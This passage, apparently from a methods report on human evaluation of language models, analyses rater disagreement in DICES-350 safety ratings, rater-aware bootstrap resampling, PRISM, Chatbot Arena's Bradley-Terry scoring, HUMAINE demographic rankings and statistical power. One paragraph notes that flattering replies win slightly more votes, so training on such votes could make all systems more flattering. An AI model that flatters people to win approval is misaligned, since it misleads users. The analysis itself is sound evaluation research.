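Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics play "a powerful role" in predicting perceptions of safety. Their model's fixed effects have an R² of 0.297, but these include the collection phase, and far less variance would remain between raters if demographics alone explained that much. The variation within groups also limits what DICES-350 can show about group averages. For two groups of about 24 raters each, the difference in *η* has a standard error of about 0.23, so a gap in unsafe ratings would have to be around 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. None of the gaps between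 racial groups is that large once men and women are combined.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used a different method on DICES-350 and also found that belonging to the same group is a poor predictor of how similarly two people will rate. For the race-and-gender groups that stood out, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.07 to 0.24 within each group and from 0.13 to 0.20 between its members and everyone else. White men agreed with one another somewhat more than with outsiders (0.22 against 0.17), while Asian women agreed with one another less (0.07 against 0.13).

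To test such differences, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters but kept each person's 350 ratings together, which correctly treats the person rather than the rating as the unit of replication. Raters in more narrowly defined groups may still agree more closely with each other. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a study of image safety, found that Black raters as a whole did not agree especially closely, but Black raters of the same age group did.

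Predicting individuals from group averages is an *ecological fallacy*. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help predict how individual people label toxic comments. Adding group-specific layers to a neural network that already represented each rater did not significantly improve its predictions.

Demographics may be more useful when the content concerns a particular group. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) reports that a method representing both the rater's demographics and those of the people a text targets predicts toxicity labels better. Homan and colleagues' main model would miss much of this effect, because within each phase it assumes the same gap between groups for every conversation. Black raters' response to the lynching conversation could differ sharply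 from White raters' without changing the groups' averages much. Adding a random slope, so that the effect of race can vary by conversation, would show how common such cases are.

### Resampling raters as well as conversations

Differences between raters also affect whether a comparison would replicate with another panel. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this with the *bootstrap*, which imitates new studies by repeatedly drawing from existing data with replacement. They compared three ways of drawing the ratings:

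- **Raters tracked across items (S1).** Draw a set of conversations and one set of raters, and use those raters for every conversation.
- **Raters redrawn for each item (S2).** Draw a set of conversations, then draw new raters separately for each one.
- **Raters tracked within batches (S3).** Draw batches of items, then draw items and raters within each batch. The raters stay the same throughout a batch.

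Suppose a study has 125 conversations and 40 ratings of each, 5,000 in all. Under S1, a harsh rater affects all 125 conversations, so severity adds the rater variance divided by 40 to the variance of the average rating. Under S2, severity is drawn separately for each rating, so it adds the rater variance divided by 5,000. If the same 40 people do all the rating, S2 understates the variance due to severity by a factor of 125.

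Pandita and colleagues compared two simulated systems. Each assigns safety labels to conversations, and its score depends on how well those labels match a human panel's. The researchers drew the panel's labels and both systems' labels from the real ratings, then changed some of system B's at random, so system A should score better. One measure, accuracy, is the share of conversations for which the system's most common label matches the panel's.

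When 30% of B's labels were changed, the accuracy comparison on DICES with 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.045 with raters tracked and 0.019 without. Both are below 0.05, but in other comparisons, tracking raters changed whether the p-value was below 0.05. The table shows the smallest number of ratings tested at which each comparison became significant.

| Data | Measure | Labels changed | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
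|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | Accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES | Precision | 30% | 50,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| Stanford toxicity | Accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Stanford toxicity | Recall | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Stanford toxicity | Mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected the Stanford toxicity data for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* by asking 17,280 people about social media comments. The same few raters labelled each batch of 20 comments, so the tracked results use S3. The fivefold increase for accuracy is about what the design effect would give. With one rating per comment, each batch in the simulation contains 20 ratings, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × ICC, which equals 5 when the ICC is 0.21. The true increase could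 be smaller or larger, because Pandita and colleagues tested no budgets between 1,000 and 2,500 or between 250 and 500.

The exact figures may not carry over to real systems. Changing labels at random makes system B noisier but doesn't make it consistently miss one kind of harm. The simulation also appears to draw separate sets of raters for A and B, so differences in rater severity don't cancel as they would if the same people rated both systems. With the same raters, tracking who gave each rating could make the test more sensitive instead of less.

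S1, which statisticians call the *pigeonhole bootstrap*, may also be slightly too cautious. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that it gives reasonable variance estimates even when the data are very unbalanced. But *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data, and explains that resampling both sides independently overestimates the variance, usually mildly. Any method that tracks raters needs a dataset with an identifier for each person, which many public datasets leave out.

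### Error or a record of harm

An evaluator who wants a single safety score for a chatbot has good reason to treat differences between raters as error. The score shouldn't depend on who was recruited, so the evaluator averages over many people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) take this position in *AltRA-Test* for most uses of human labels, where they think the signal that raters share is what matters. They accept that other studies aim instead to capture different perspectives.

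On the second view, the average can hide information that a safety evaluation should collect. Kumar and colleagues found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. If these raters recognise harm that others miss, or are the people the comments would hurt, a panel with few of them will underestimate the harm. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes models that treat disagreement as systematic variation between raters instead of noise around a hidden true label. *Whose View of Safety?* makes a similar case for image generators. It found that demographic groups differed in which images they considered harmful, and that these differences depended on context.

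An unsafe rating in DICES records a rater's judgement about a reply, not whether the reply hurt the rater. A rater can recognise an insult aimed at another group or misread a harmless joke. The ratings can therefore suggest whom a reply might harm, but confirming this would require asking raters how the reply affected them.

Disagreement can also come from rater error, poor task design or low-quality items, and Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish these from sincere beliefs. A rater who is consistently severe over 350 conversations is unlikely to be making random errors, but could have misunderstood the questions. Asking raters to judge some conversations twice would help measure random error, and asking for their reasons would help identify misunderstandings.

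Demographics explain only a small share of the variance, which is a reason not to treat a group's average as the opinion of everyone in it. The variation within groups may also contain information about harm, because an objection can be sincere and important even if it comes from a few people with nothing recorded in common.

### What each view implies for reporting

The choice between these views affects which number an evaluator should report and whether that number or its margin of error should reflect differences between raters.

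| Quantity reported | Question it answers | Role of differences between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all raters | How safe does the average rater find the chatbot? | They widen the margin of error |
| Mean for one group | How safe does the average member of this group find it? | Differences between groups are a result, and differences within them widen the margin of error |
| Share who object to a reply | How many people consider this reply unsafe? | They are the result |

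The mean rating of even a single reply can hide disagreement. Homan and colleagues code safe as 0, unsure as 1 and unsafe as 2. A reply has a mean of 1 if every rater is unsure, or if half call it safe and half call it unsafe. The share of raters who call it unsafe is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

A majority vote hides even more, since a reply gets the same label whether 45% of raters consider it unsafe or none do. In DICES-350, safety experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe although the crowd's majority vote was safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A large minority of the crowd may have objected to some of the 30%.

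The share of raters who object to a reply is a noisy measure in small groups, especially if the evaluator reports whichever group objects most. Suppose five groups of 21 raters all have a true objection rate of 33%. Each observed share has a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest of the five would average about 45%. Partial pooling reduces this problem, but an evaluator who treats disagreement as information still has to estimate how much of it is noise.

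### Better on average, worse for one group

Suppose a developer replaces one chatbot with another, and the same 104 raters judge both. In this invented example, 23 of the raters belong to a group that the new chatbot's jokes often target.

| Raters | Old chatbot: unsafe ratings | New chatbot: unsafe ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted group (23) | 30% | 45% |
| Everyone else (81) | 35% | 25% |
| All raters (104) | 34% | 29% |

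The new chatbot looks safer overall because the improvement for 81 people outweighs the deterioration for 23. If the targeted group made up more than 40% of the raters, the old chatbot would look safer. Weighting the raters to match the population of users would make the average more representative, but it would still hide the increase from 30% to 45% for the targeted group.

DICES can't show whether this happens in practice, because its conversations don't compare two chatbots. Omar and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether language models could replace human raters. Their test replaces one human label per conversation with the language model's label and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a small margin. On DICES-350, four language models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three of them failed among Latine raters. Failing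 doesn't prove that a language model is a worse rater for that group, because passing requires positive evidence that the model is good enough. Latine raters also agreed with one another more than most groups did, which may have made their agreement harder to match.

If the same people rate both chatbots, a change that affects one group is easier to detect than a difference between groups. In DICES-350, the share of conversations that a person flags has an estimated standard deviation of about 18 percentage points within a group. If 23 members of the targeted group rated the old chatbot and another 23 rated the new one, the estimated change would have a standard error of at least 5 points. If the same 23 people rated both, differences in how readily they flag conversations would cancel out. Even if the size of the change varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard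 error would be only about 3 points, and an average increase of 15 points would be easy to detect.

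## Live conversations and pairwise votes

All the DICES-350 raters judged the same conversations. People who chat live with a system write their own prompts, so each judges replies that nobody else sees. Many large evaluations now use live conversations, and most of these collect votes between two replies instead of scores.

### PRISM: raters who write their own prompts

For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Nearly all of them took part in the conversations, holding 8,011 with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from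 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation alone, offering two replies at each turn.

Systems can be compared cleanly only on their replies to the same opening prompt. One person scored the four replies side by side, so that person's severity, their feelings about the subject and the difficulty of the prompt affect all four scores alike. Later turns can't be used to compare systems, because both replies come from the system that won the opening turn.

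Comparing participants with one another is harder because no two PRISM participants rate the same item. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of raters, had to exclude PRISM for this reason. If one person scores system A ten points above B and another scores B ten points above A, their tastes may differ, or A may answer the first person's question better. The rater-by-system interaction is therefore confounded with the system-by-item interaction, and each rater's severity with the difficulty of their prompts.

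Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by ranking the systems on a subset of 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Sixty conversations also happened to open with a version of "Hello", and fourteen by asking whether God exists. Scores varied widely even within these groups, but the people in them had chosen their own prompts and didn't all see the same replies.

Kirk and colleagues also considered how individuals use the scale, imagining an optimist who scores replies in the 70s and a pessimist who gives 20 or less. If the pessimist just uses the slider differently, standardising each person's scores is the right correction. But if the pessimist belongs to a community that all the systems serve badly, standardising would erase a real complaint. The researchers say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The choice didn't affect how the systems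 ranked. Rankings from raw and standardised scores had a correlation of 1.0, which is unsurprising given random assignment.

The choice of people mattered more. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, systems in the middle of the ranking often changed places. Rankings also differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 was four places lower among participants born in the United States, llama-7b seven places lower in Asia and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is chance, because a region needed only 20 people to be included, and 20 people supply at most about 480 opening scores, or 23 per system.

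The ranking is now out of date. Cohere's command did well throughout and GPT-4 did not reach the top, which was surprising at the time. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to the controversial topics and partly to refusals, which lowered a reply's score by about nine points.

### What a pairwise vote cancels

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous systems and votes for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose votes because it is difficult to hold so many people to a consistent grading rubric. The rating equation shows what this choice achieves. If a rater had scored both replies, the scores would have been

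score for A = *μ* + *S*(A) + *I* + *R* + *RS*(A) + *RI* + *e*(A)

score for B = *μ* + *S*(B) + *I* + *R* + *RS*(B) + *RI* + *e*(B)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = [*S*(A) − *S*(B)] + [*RS*(A) − *RS*(B)] + [*e*(A) − *e*(B)]

The rater votes for A if the difference between their scores for A and B is positive. Severity *R* and the item terms *I* and *RI* cancel out of this difference because they affect both scores equally. A severe rater who would have scored the replies 2 and 3 and a lenient one who would have scored them 5 and 6 both vote for B. The rater-by-system interaction remains, so someone who likes short answers may vote for A every time if A's replies are shorter.

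Severity can still affect the results because Arena also offers "tie" and "both are bad" buttons, and a severe rater will presumably press the second more often. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller arena, counts both as half a win for each side. Suppose a rater would choose A 80% of the time but votes "both are bad" in half of the comparisons. That rater's average vote for A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%, so severity shrinks A's lead without reversing it. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a reanalysis of Arena votes, instead excludes "both bad" votes, which avoids the shrinkage but gives severe raters less influence.

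### The Bradley-Terry model

Most leaderboards turn votes into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each system a single strength *β*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*(A) − *β*(B))))

The predicted split of votes between two models depends only on the difference in their strengths. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths *β* by 400/ln 10, or about 174. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of votes against the other, and a model with a 400-point lead about 91%.

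Every voter has the same strengths in this version. To let voters differ, the analyst adds a term for each rater's particular liking for each system:

log-odds that rater *r* chooses A = *β*(A) − *β*(B) + *u*(*r*, A) − *u*(*r*, B)

The *u* terms are the rater-by-system interaction, and the analyst estimates their variance in the same way as the variance of random slopes in rating data. The model has no random intercept for severity because severity would cancel when a rater compares two systems. Replacing the rater *r* with a group, such as an age band, gives a model of differences between groups.

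Some models include rater terms but don't allow raters to have different tastes. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which built a mental-health dataset from clinicians' judgements, gives each annotator one offset and one slope between 0.5 and 2, both the same for every answer. A slope in that range can stretch or shrink an annotator's preferences but can't reverse them.

Suppose half the raters choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half choose A 30% of the time. A wins 60% of the votes, which gives it a 70-point lead on a leaderboard. Scored separately, A leads by 382 points among the first half and trails by 147 among the second. A randomly chosen rater has a 60% chance of voting for A, but neither group chooses A at that rate.

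If half of voters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, an evaluator with one vote per person couldn't distinguish them from a population in which everyone chooses A 60% of the time. The evaluator could detect the difference by collecting a second vote from each person. If everyone had a 60% preference, a person's two votes would match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In the divided population, they would match 82% of the time in the first half and 58% in the second, or 70% overall.

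A single strength per system can also misstate the odds between particular systems. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one system were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For systems from the same company, the factor was 1.12. They attribute this to raters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Raters' tastes could also contribute. Somebody who likes one version will usually like the next, so the *u* terms nearly cancel and differences in taste do little to pull the result towards 50%. Correcting the odds hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters mainly to developers who want to know how much better a new version is than the old one.

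### HUMAINE: votes by demographic group

HUMAINE is an ongoing evaluation by researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports HUMAINE results for 28 systems, from 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous systems for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. The researchers recruited participants from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

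Their model is a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with ties. For each comparison it calculates

*η* = *θ*(A) − *θ*(B) + [*u*(A) − *u*(B)] / √3

where *θ* is a system's strength across all groups and *u* is the sum of three adjustments, for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the proportions e^*η* (A wins), *ν* (tie) and e^(−*η*) (B wins). The adjustments are partially pooled, with a separate variance for each of the three characteristics. Finally, the researchers weight the groups to match the census.

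Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 systems. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Ranks exaggerate small differences between nearly equal systems, and Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked systems are statistically indistinguishable.

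Simpler measures of disagreement, without the partial pooling that Petrova and colleagues use, are more exposed to chance. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses HUMAINE votes on 15 systems and measures how likely two groups are to prefer opposite systems in a pair. The smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, about 13 for each of the 105 pairs. If 60% of a group truly prefers A, B will still win a majority of 13 sampled votes about 23% of the time.

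The HUMAINE model distinguishes between groups but not between individual raters. It predicts the same preferences for two people of the same age group, ethnicity and politics, and it treats two votes from one person as if they came from two similar people. Yet people could take part once for every group they belonged to, and again in later batches. The hierarchical model helps to work out whether a preference goes with someone's age or their politics, but it does not account for repeated votes by the same person, although Petrova and colleagues say that it deals with this overlap.

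This probably makes the published intervals only slightly too narrow. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the project had about 50,800 decisive votes from 23,707 people by June 2026, or just over two each, and covered 51 systems. If pairs are drawn at random, two comparisons by the same person share a system only 8% of the time. With so few votes per person and so little overlap, the data could also hardly support a separate *u* for every rater and system. Terms for broader tastes, such as a random slope for reply length, are more practical because every vote provides some information about them.

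Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in people's style of judging (such as whether one quality or all of them decided the vote), not in which system they chose. Most of the variation in style therefore lies within demographic groups, as it did for chatbot safety. Style is partly personal, since people were 2.7 times as likely as chance would predict to repeat a style in another comparison.

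It's less clear how much individuals differ in which systems they prefer. Prolific concludes that people who pick a winner mostly agree on which reply is better, because features of the conversation predict 66% of votes and adding a rater's own past reasoning improves this by only about a percentage point. But no two people vote on the same conversation, so HUMAINE provides no direct measure of their agreement. Prolific accepts that the other 34% could be real preference that its methods miss or inconsistency in each person's votes, and says it hasn't yet run the test–retest study that would separate the two.

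A person's country predicts almost nothing about their next vote, but it can still move a system several places in that country's ranking. Prolific found that DeepSeek's systems and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while the reverse was true of the Claude Opus and GPT-chat systems. Small differences in votes can shift rankings this much because neighbouring systems in the middle of the leaderboard are nearly tied, and winning 52% of votes instead of 50% adds 14 points to a system's rating.

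### Votes or voters in Arena's intervals

In the divided population, where A wins 60% of votes, the variance of a single vote is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between raters account for 0.09 of this, because each half's rate of voting for A is 30 percentage points from the average. The ICC is therefore 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The table shows how precisely 1,000 votes estimate the 60%, depending on how many people cast them.

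| People | Votes each | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | 54% to 66% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points | 41% to 79% |

An interval that treats votes as independent would be 57% to 63% in every row. With only ten voters, the evaluator couldn't tell which system most people prefer.

Arena's published intervals are of this kind. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues considered a bootstrap and the *sandwich estimator*, a formula that remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right. They chose the sandwich estimator and treated each vote as a separate observation. The company's current software also uses a formula. LMArena, as the company was then called, published an example that reads three columns of the data, two for the systems and one for the winner. Without a column for the voter, the calculation can't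 group votes by person. *RSI Arena* resamples battles, so it doesn't group votes by person either.

Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like and says more votes make the leaderboard more reliable, though repeat votes help less than votes from new people. Narrow intervals also affect the range of ranks Arena publishes for each system, because Arena calculates the best and worst possible rank from those intervals.

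How much wider the intervals should be depends on how concentrated the voting is. Recent public data often don't show this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that its Arena data omit the voter's identity. An early release identified users, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found 13,383 of them. Only 115 took part in 25 or more battles, but they wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, so they account for about a fifth of the roughly 30,000 battles.

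These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect:

1. The average user cast about two votes. But a vote picked at random comes, on average, from someone who cast about 25, because heavy users supply so many of the votes.
2. That leaves 24 other votes by the same person. There were 20 systems and each battle involves two, so about 2.4 of the 24 concern any given system.
3. The design effect for a system's score is then about 1 + 2.4 × ICC. With an ICC of 0.1, the intervals should be 11% wider. With the 0.375 of the divided population, they should be 38% wider.

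This counts only a rater's liking for one particular system. A general taste, such as a preference for long answers, would also correlate a rater's votes on different systems and widen the intervals further. Today's Arena has many more systems, which weakens the effect, but its voting may be more or less concentrated than in 2023. The listing rule in Arena (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes for a system but sets no minimum number of voters.

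If the platform records who voted, the remedy is simple. One option is a bootstrap that resamples people, as for the safety ratings. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) instead uses a formula for its arena of systems that operate a computer. The formula starts from the difference between each vote's result and the model's prediction. The ordinary sandwich estimator squares these differences one by one, whereas the *clustered* version adds up each rater's differences before squaring the total. Within that total, the differences mostly cancel if the rater's votes are unrelated, but accumulate if the rater keeps favouring one system. For raters with ten votes each in the divided population, clustering makes the variance 4.4 times as large, which matches the second row of the table.

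The formula needs many judges. Kovuru and Jannu illustrate this with 211 invented votes on five systems. The arena would publish intervals if 211 people had cast the votes, but not if only three had, because there would then be fewer judges than systems to estimate.

### Rankings for individual voters

To test how well the overall ranking represents individuals, Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each of the 115 heavy voters and compared each ranking with the one from all users. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry strengths and 0.43 with *Elo ratings*, which start every system at the same score and adjust it after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users' preferences bear little resemblance to the consensus, and suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences.

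Noise is a more likely reason for the 0.04 correlation. A person with 59 battles has seen each of the 20 systems about six times, and a system that won or lost every time has no finite Bradley-Terry strength without an added penalty. Elo ratings change by at most 32 points per vote, so a few lucky wins can't move a system far from its starting point, which is somewhat like partial pooling. Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so the large gap between the two correlations must come from the methods.

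Even the 0.43 underestimates how closely people's real preferences match the consensus, because chance variation in each person's ranking weakens the correlation. People also brought different topics to the site, so some of the disagreement comes from the prompts, as in PRISM. A hierarchical model that estimates the *u* terms for all users together would account for the small number of votes. A simpler check would be to fit each person's ranking on half of their votes and see whether it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

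Several people have to judge the same replies before differences in their taste can be separated from differences in topic. *Whose Gold?* uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six systems.

### What votes leave out

Subtracting one reply's score from the other removes the rater's severity, but it also removes everything else the two replies have in common, including how good they are. A rater who would score two replies 90 and 80 casts the same vote as one who would score them 15 and 5. In HUMAINE, 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, and the votes can't show whether both systems were trustworthy or neither was. A "both are bad" button recovers some of this information, but only if the analysis keeps those votes separate from other ties. Kovuru and Jannu record them under a separate label, then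 count them as ties in the ratings.

Votes also can't reveal a change that affects every system. Prolific found that, in comparisons between the same two systems, the more flattering reply won slightly more often. If developers train on such votes, all systems could become more flattering while their leaderboard positions stayed the same. Average scores could fall if people came to dislike the change, though raters might get used to it.

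Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM partly because an analyst can turn scores into rankings but can't recover scores from rankings. Scores also show how strongly a person prefers one reply to another. If score differences are roughly normal and two systems are close in quality, 1,000 pairwise votes carry about as much information on the gap between them as 640 pairs of scores.

The advantage is smaller if people use the scale inconsistently. In the few cases where PRISM participants scored an identical reply to an identical prompt twice, the two scores differed by a median of 1 point out of 100 and a mean of 5.8, which suggests that most participants were fairly consistent within a session. As with the translation ratings, a bigger problem is that raters differ in how much of the scale they use, which gives some more influence than others. Votes avoid this problem, and Kirk and colleagues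 say that, in hindsight, it might have been better to collect rankings as well.

An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both scores and votes by asking each person to score two replies side by side. The reply with the higher score gets that person's vote, and how strict the person is doesn't affect it. The scores also show whether either reply was good, although a low average may partly reflect strict raters or difficult prompts.

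## How many raters an evaluation needs

Raters' disagreement about which system is better averages out only as more people take part. An evaluation therefore needs more raters when they disagree more or when the evaluator wants to detect a smaller difference.

### The variance of a difference between systems

In a crossed design with *n*ᵣ raters and *n*ᵢ items, the estimated difference between two systems has the variance

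σ²(rater slope)/*n*ᵣ + σ²(item slope)/*n*ᵢ + 2σ²(*e*)/(*n*ᵣ*n*ᵢ)

The rater slope variance is twice the rater-by-system variance σ²(*RS*), because each rater's gap between the systems is a difference between two *RS* terms. The item slope variance measures how much the gap varies from item to item, for instance because B writes better code than A but worse poems. The residual variance counts twice because each gap is one noisy score minus another. Unlike the coefficient *G* in the emoji benchmark, the formula doesn't require an estimate of how much the systems truly differ.

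In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues give realistic values for these variances. They rescaled six sets of human ratings to 0–1 and fitted a mixed model with random intercepts and slopes for both raters and items. They chose two sets of standard deviations from the results and considered the high-variance set typical of most of the data.

| Setting | Rater slope | Item slope | Residual |
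|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Low variance | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Suppose an evaluator can collect 3,000 ratings of each system. The next table compares two ways of allocating them in the high-variance setting, with variances in ten-thousandths.

| Source of variance | 3 raters × 1,000 items | 30 raters × 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rater slopes | 40.33 | 4.03 |
| Item slopes | 0.20 | 1.96 |
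| Residual | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | 40.98 | 6.44 |
| Standard error | 0.064 | 0.025 |

On a seven-point scale, these standard errors are 0.38 points with three raters and 0.15 with 30. With three raters, 98% of the variance comes from their disagreement about the systems, so adding more items would hardly reduce the standard error. In the low-variance setting, the standard errors are 0.024 and 0.015, so 30 raters are still better, but by less.

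For a fixed number of ratings, the variance is smallest when the ratio of raters to items equals the ratio of the rater slope variance to the item slope variance. This gives about 43 raters and 70 items in the high-variance setting, and 17 raters and 178 items in the low-variance setting. The exact split matters little near the optimum. Going from 30 raters to 43 in the high-variance setting reduces the standard error by only 3%.

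### The power of typical evaluations

Card and colleagues examined the human evaluations in papers from EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing. They found 117 comparisons on rating scales between a new system and its best competitor. About 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design collected three ratings per item. More than a quarter of the experiments didn't report the number of raters.

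Card and colleagues then estimated the power of such designs by simulation:

1. Assume a true difference between the systems and a set of variances.
2. Draw raters, items and noise at random, and calculate the scores they would produce.
3. Fit the mixed model and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
4. Repeat this 200 times. Power is the share of the simulated experiments that detect the difference.

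In the high-variance setting, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power (80%) only for differences of about 0.2 or more, which is 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Even in the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more raters.

The formula gives similar answers. With three raters, 100 items and high variance, the standard error is 0.068. If the true difference is 0.2, the estimated difference would exceed 1.96 standard errors about 83% of the time. But 1.96, the threshold Card and colleagues used, is meant for large samples. Three raters leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating how much raters disagree, which raises the threshold to 4.30 and lowers power to roughly 40%. The typical design was therefore weaker than the simulations suggest.

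Low power also exaggerates the differences that evaluators find. With a standard error of 0.068, an estimate has to be at least 0.134 to be significant even by the lenient threshold. If the true difference is 0.05, every significant estimate in the right direction is more than two and a half times the true value.

The formula also gives a minimum number of raters. The table shows how many raters an evaluation needs for 80% power in a *t*-test on their individual gaps, if each rater rates so many items that only the variation in rater slopes matters.

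| True difference (0 to 1 scale) | On a seven-point scale | High variance | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 points | 5 raters | 3 raters |
| 0.10 | 0.6 points | 12 raters | 4 raters |
| 0.05 | 0.3 points | 40 raters | 8 raters |

With a realistic number of items, the evaluator needs more raters than this. Once the numbers are large, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of raters needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a similar rule for pairwise preferences whose margin varies by prompt. The number of judgements needed is inversely proportional to the average squared margin, so halving every margin quadruples the number needed.

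### Treating ordered scores as numbers

Card and colleagues treated ratings as normally distributed numbers, which they called an imperfect assumption. Howcroft and Rieser (2021) argue in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* that this common practice makes evaluations even less powerful. In their simulations, mixed models for ordered categories detected small differences between systems better, especially when the variance was high.

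One likely reason is that the scale compresses differences near its end. The cumulative logit model from the health-message study, with its example thresholds, shows this when every rater finds B better than A by one logit. A rater of average severity then gives A an average of 4.0 and B 5.0, while a rater three logits more lenient gives them 6.5 and 6.8. The raters agree on how much better B is, but their gaps are 1.0 and 0.3 points. A linear model treats this as disagreement about the systems, which inflates the rater slope variance and the number of raters the formula gives.

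*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends ordered logistic models for evaluations graded by people, language models or both. These models can include a term for each grader's severity and an interaction between grader and system.

### What happens without the random slope

If an analyst gives raters and items random intercepts but no random slopes, variation across raters and items in the gap between the systems ends up in the residual. The model then divides the residual variance by the number of ratings, when it should divide the raters' share by the number of raters. The table shows the consequences in the high-variance setting when two systems are equally good on average and the analyst tests at the 5% level.

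| Design | True standard error | Reported standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters × 100 items | 0.068 | 0.022 | 52% |
| 3 raters × 1,000 items | 0.064 | 0.007 | 83% |
| 30 raters × 100 items | 0.025 | 0.007 | 58% |

Rating more items makes the problem worse, because the reported standard error keeps shrinking while the true one barely changes. With 30 raters, much of the problem comes from the missing item slopes. A model that omits only the rater slopes would have a false-positive rate of about 23%. These figures are calculated from the formula, but Oberpriller and colleagues' simulations of plants on mountains produced similarly high rates.

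Card and colleagues followed the strict approach that Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily took in a 2013 article on confirmatory tests, subtitled "Keep it maximal". Card and colleagues also warned that simulations in which all raters are identical might overestimate power.

Matuschek and colleagues objected that when the data can't support so many variances, maximal models can fail to converge, or lose power by guarding against variation that isn't there. Card and colleagues left out the correlations between intercepts and slopes, partly because of convergence problems. In three of their six datasets, the estimated standard deviation of the raters' intercepts was zero.

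Including a rater slope, which allows raters to disagree about the gap, reduces a test's power more when there are fewer raters. If three raters actually agree about the gap, a test with the slope needs a true difference about twice as large to reach 80% power as a test without it. With 30 raters, the difference needs to be only about 4% larger. The loss of power therefore matters most for small panels, but leaving out the slope also does the most damage there if raters disagree. An evaluator with three raters has no good option except to recruit more or to limit the claim to those three people.

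### Two evaluations from 2026

*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, September 2026) used random intercepts for its main analysis and random slopes as a check. In the study, 31 older adults read four short health stories written by a language model. Two were tailored to the reader's habits and difficulties, and two were the same for everyone. One story of each kind was humorous.

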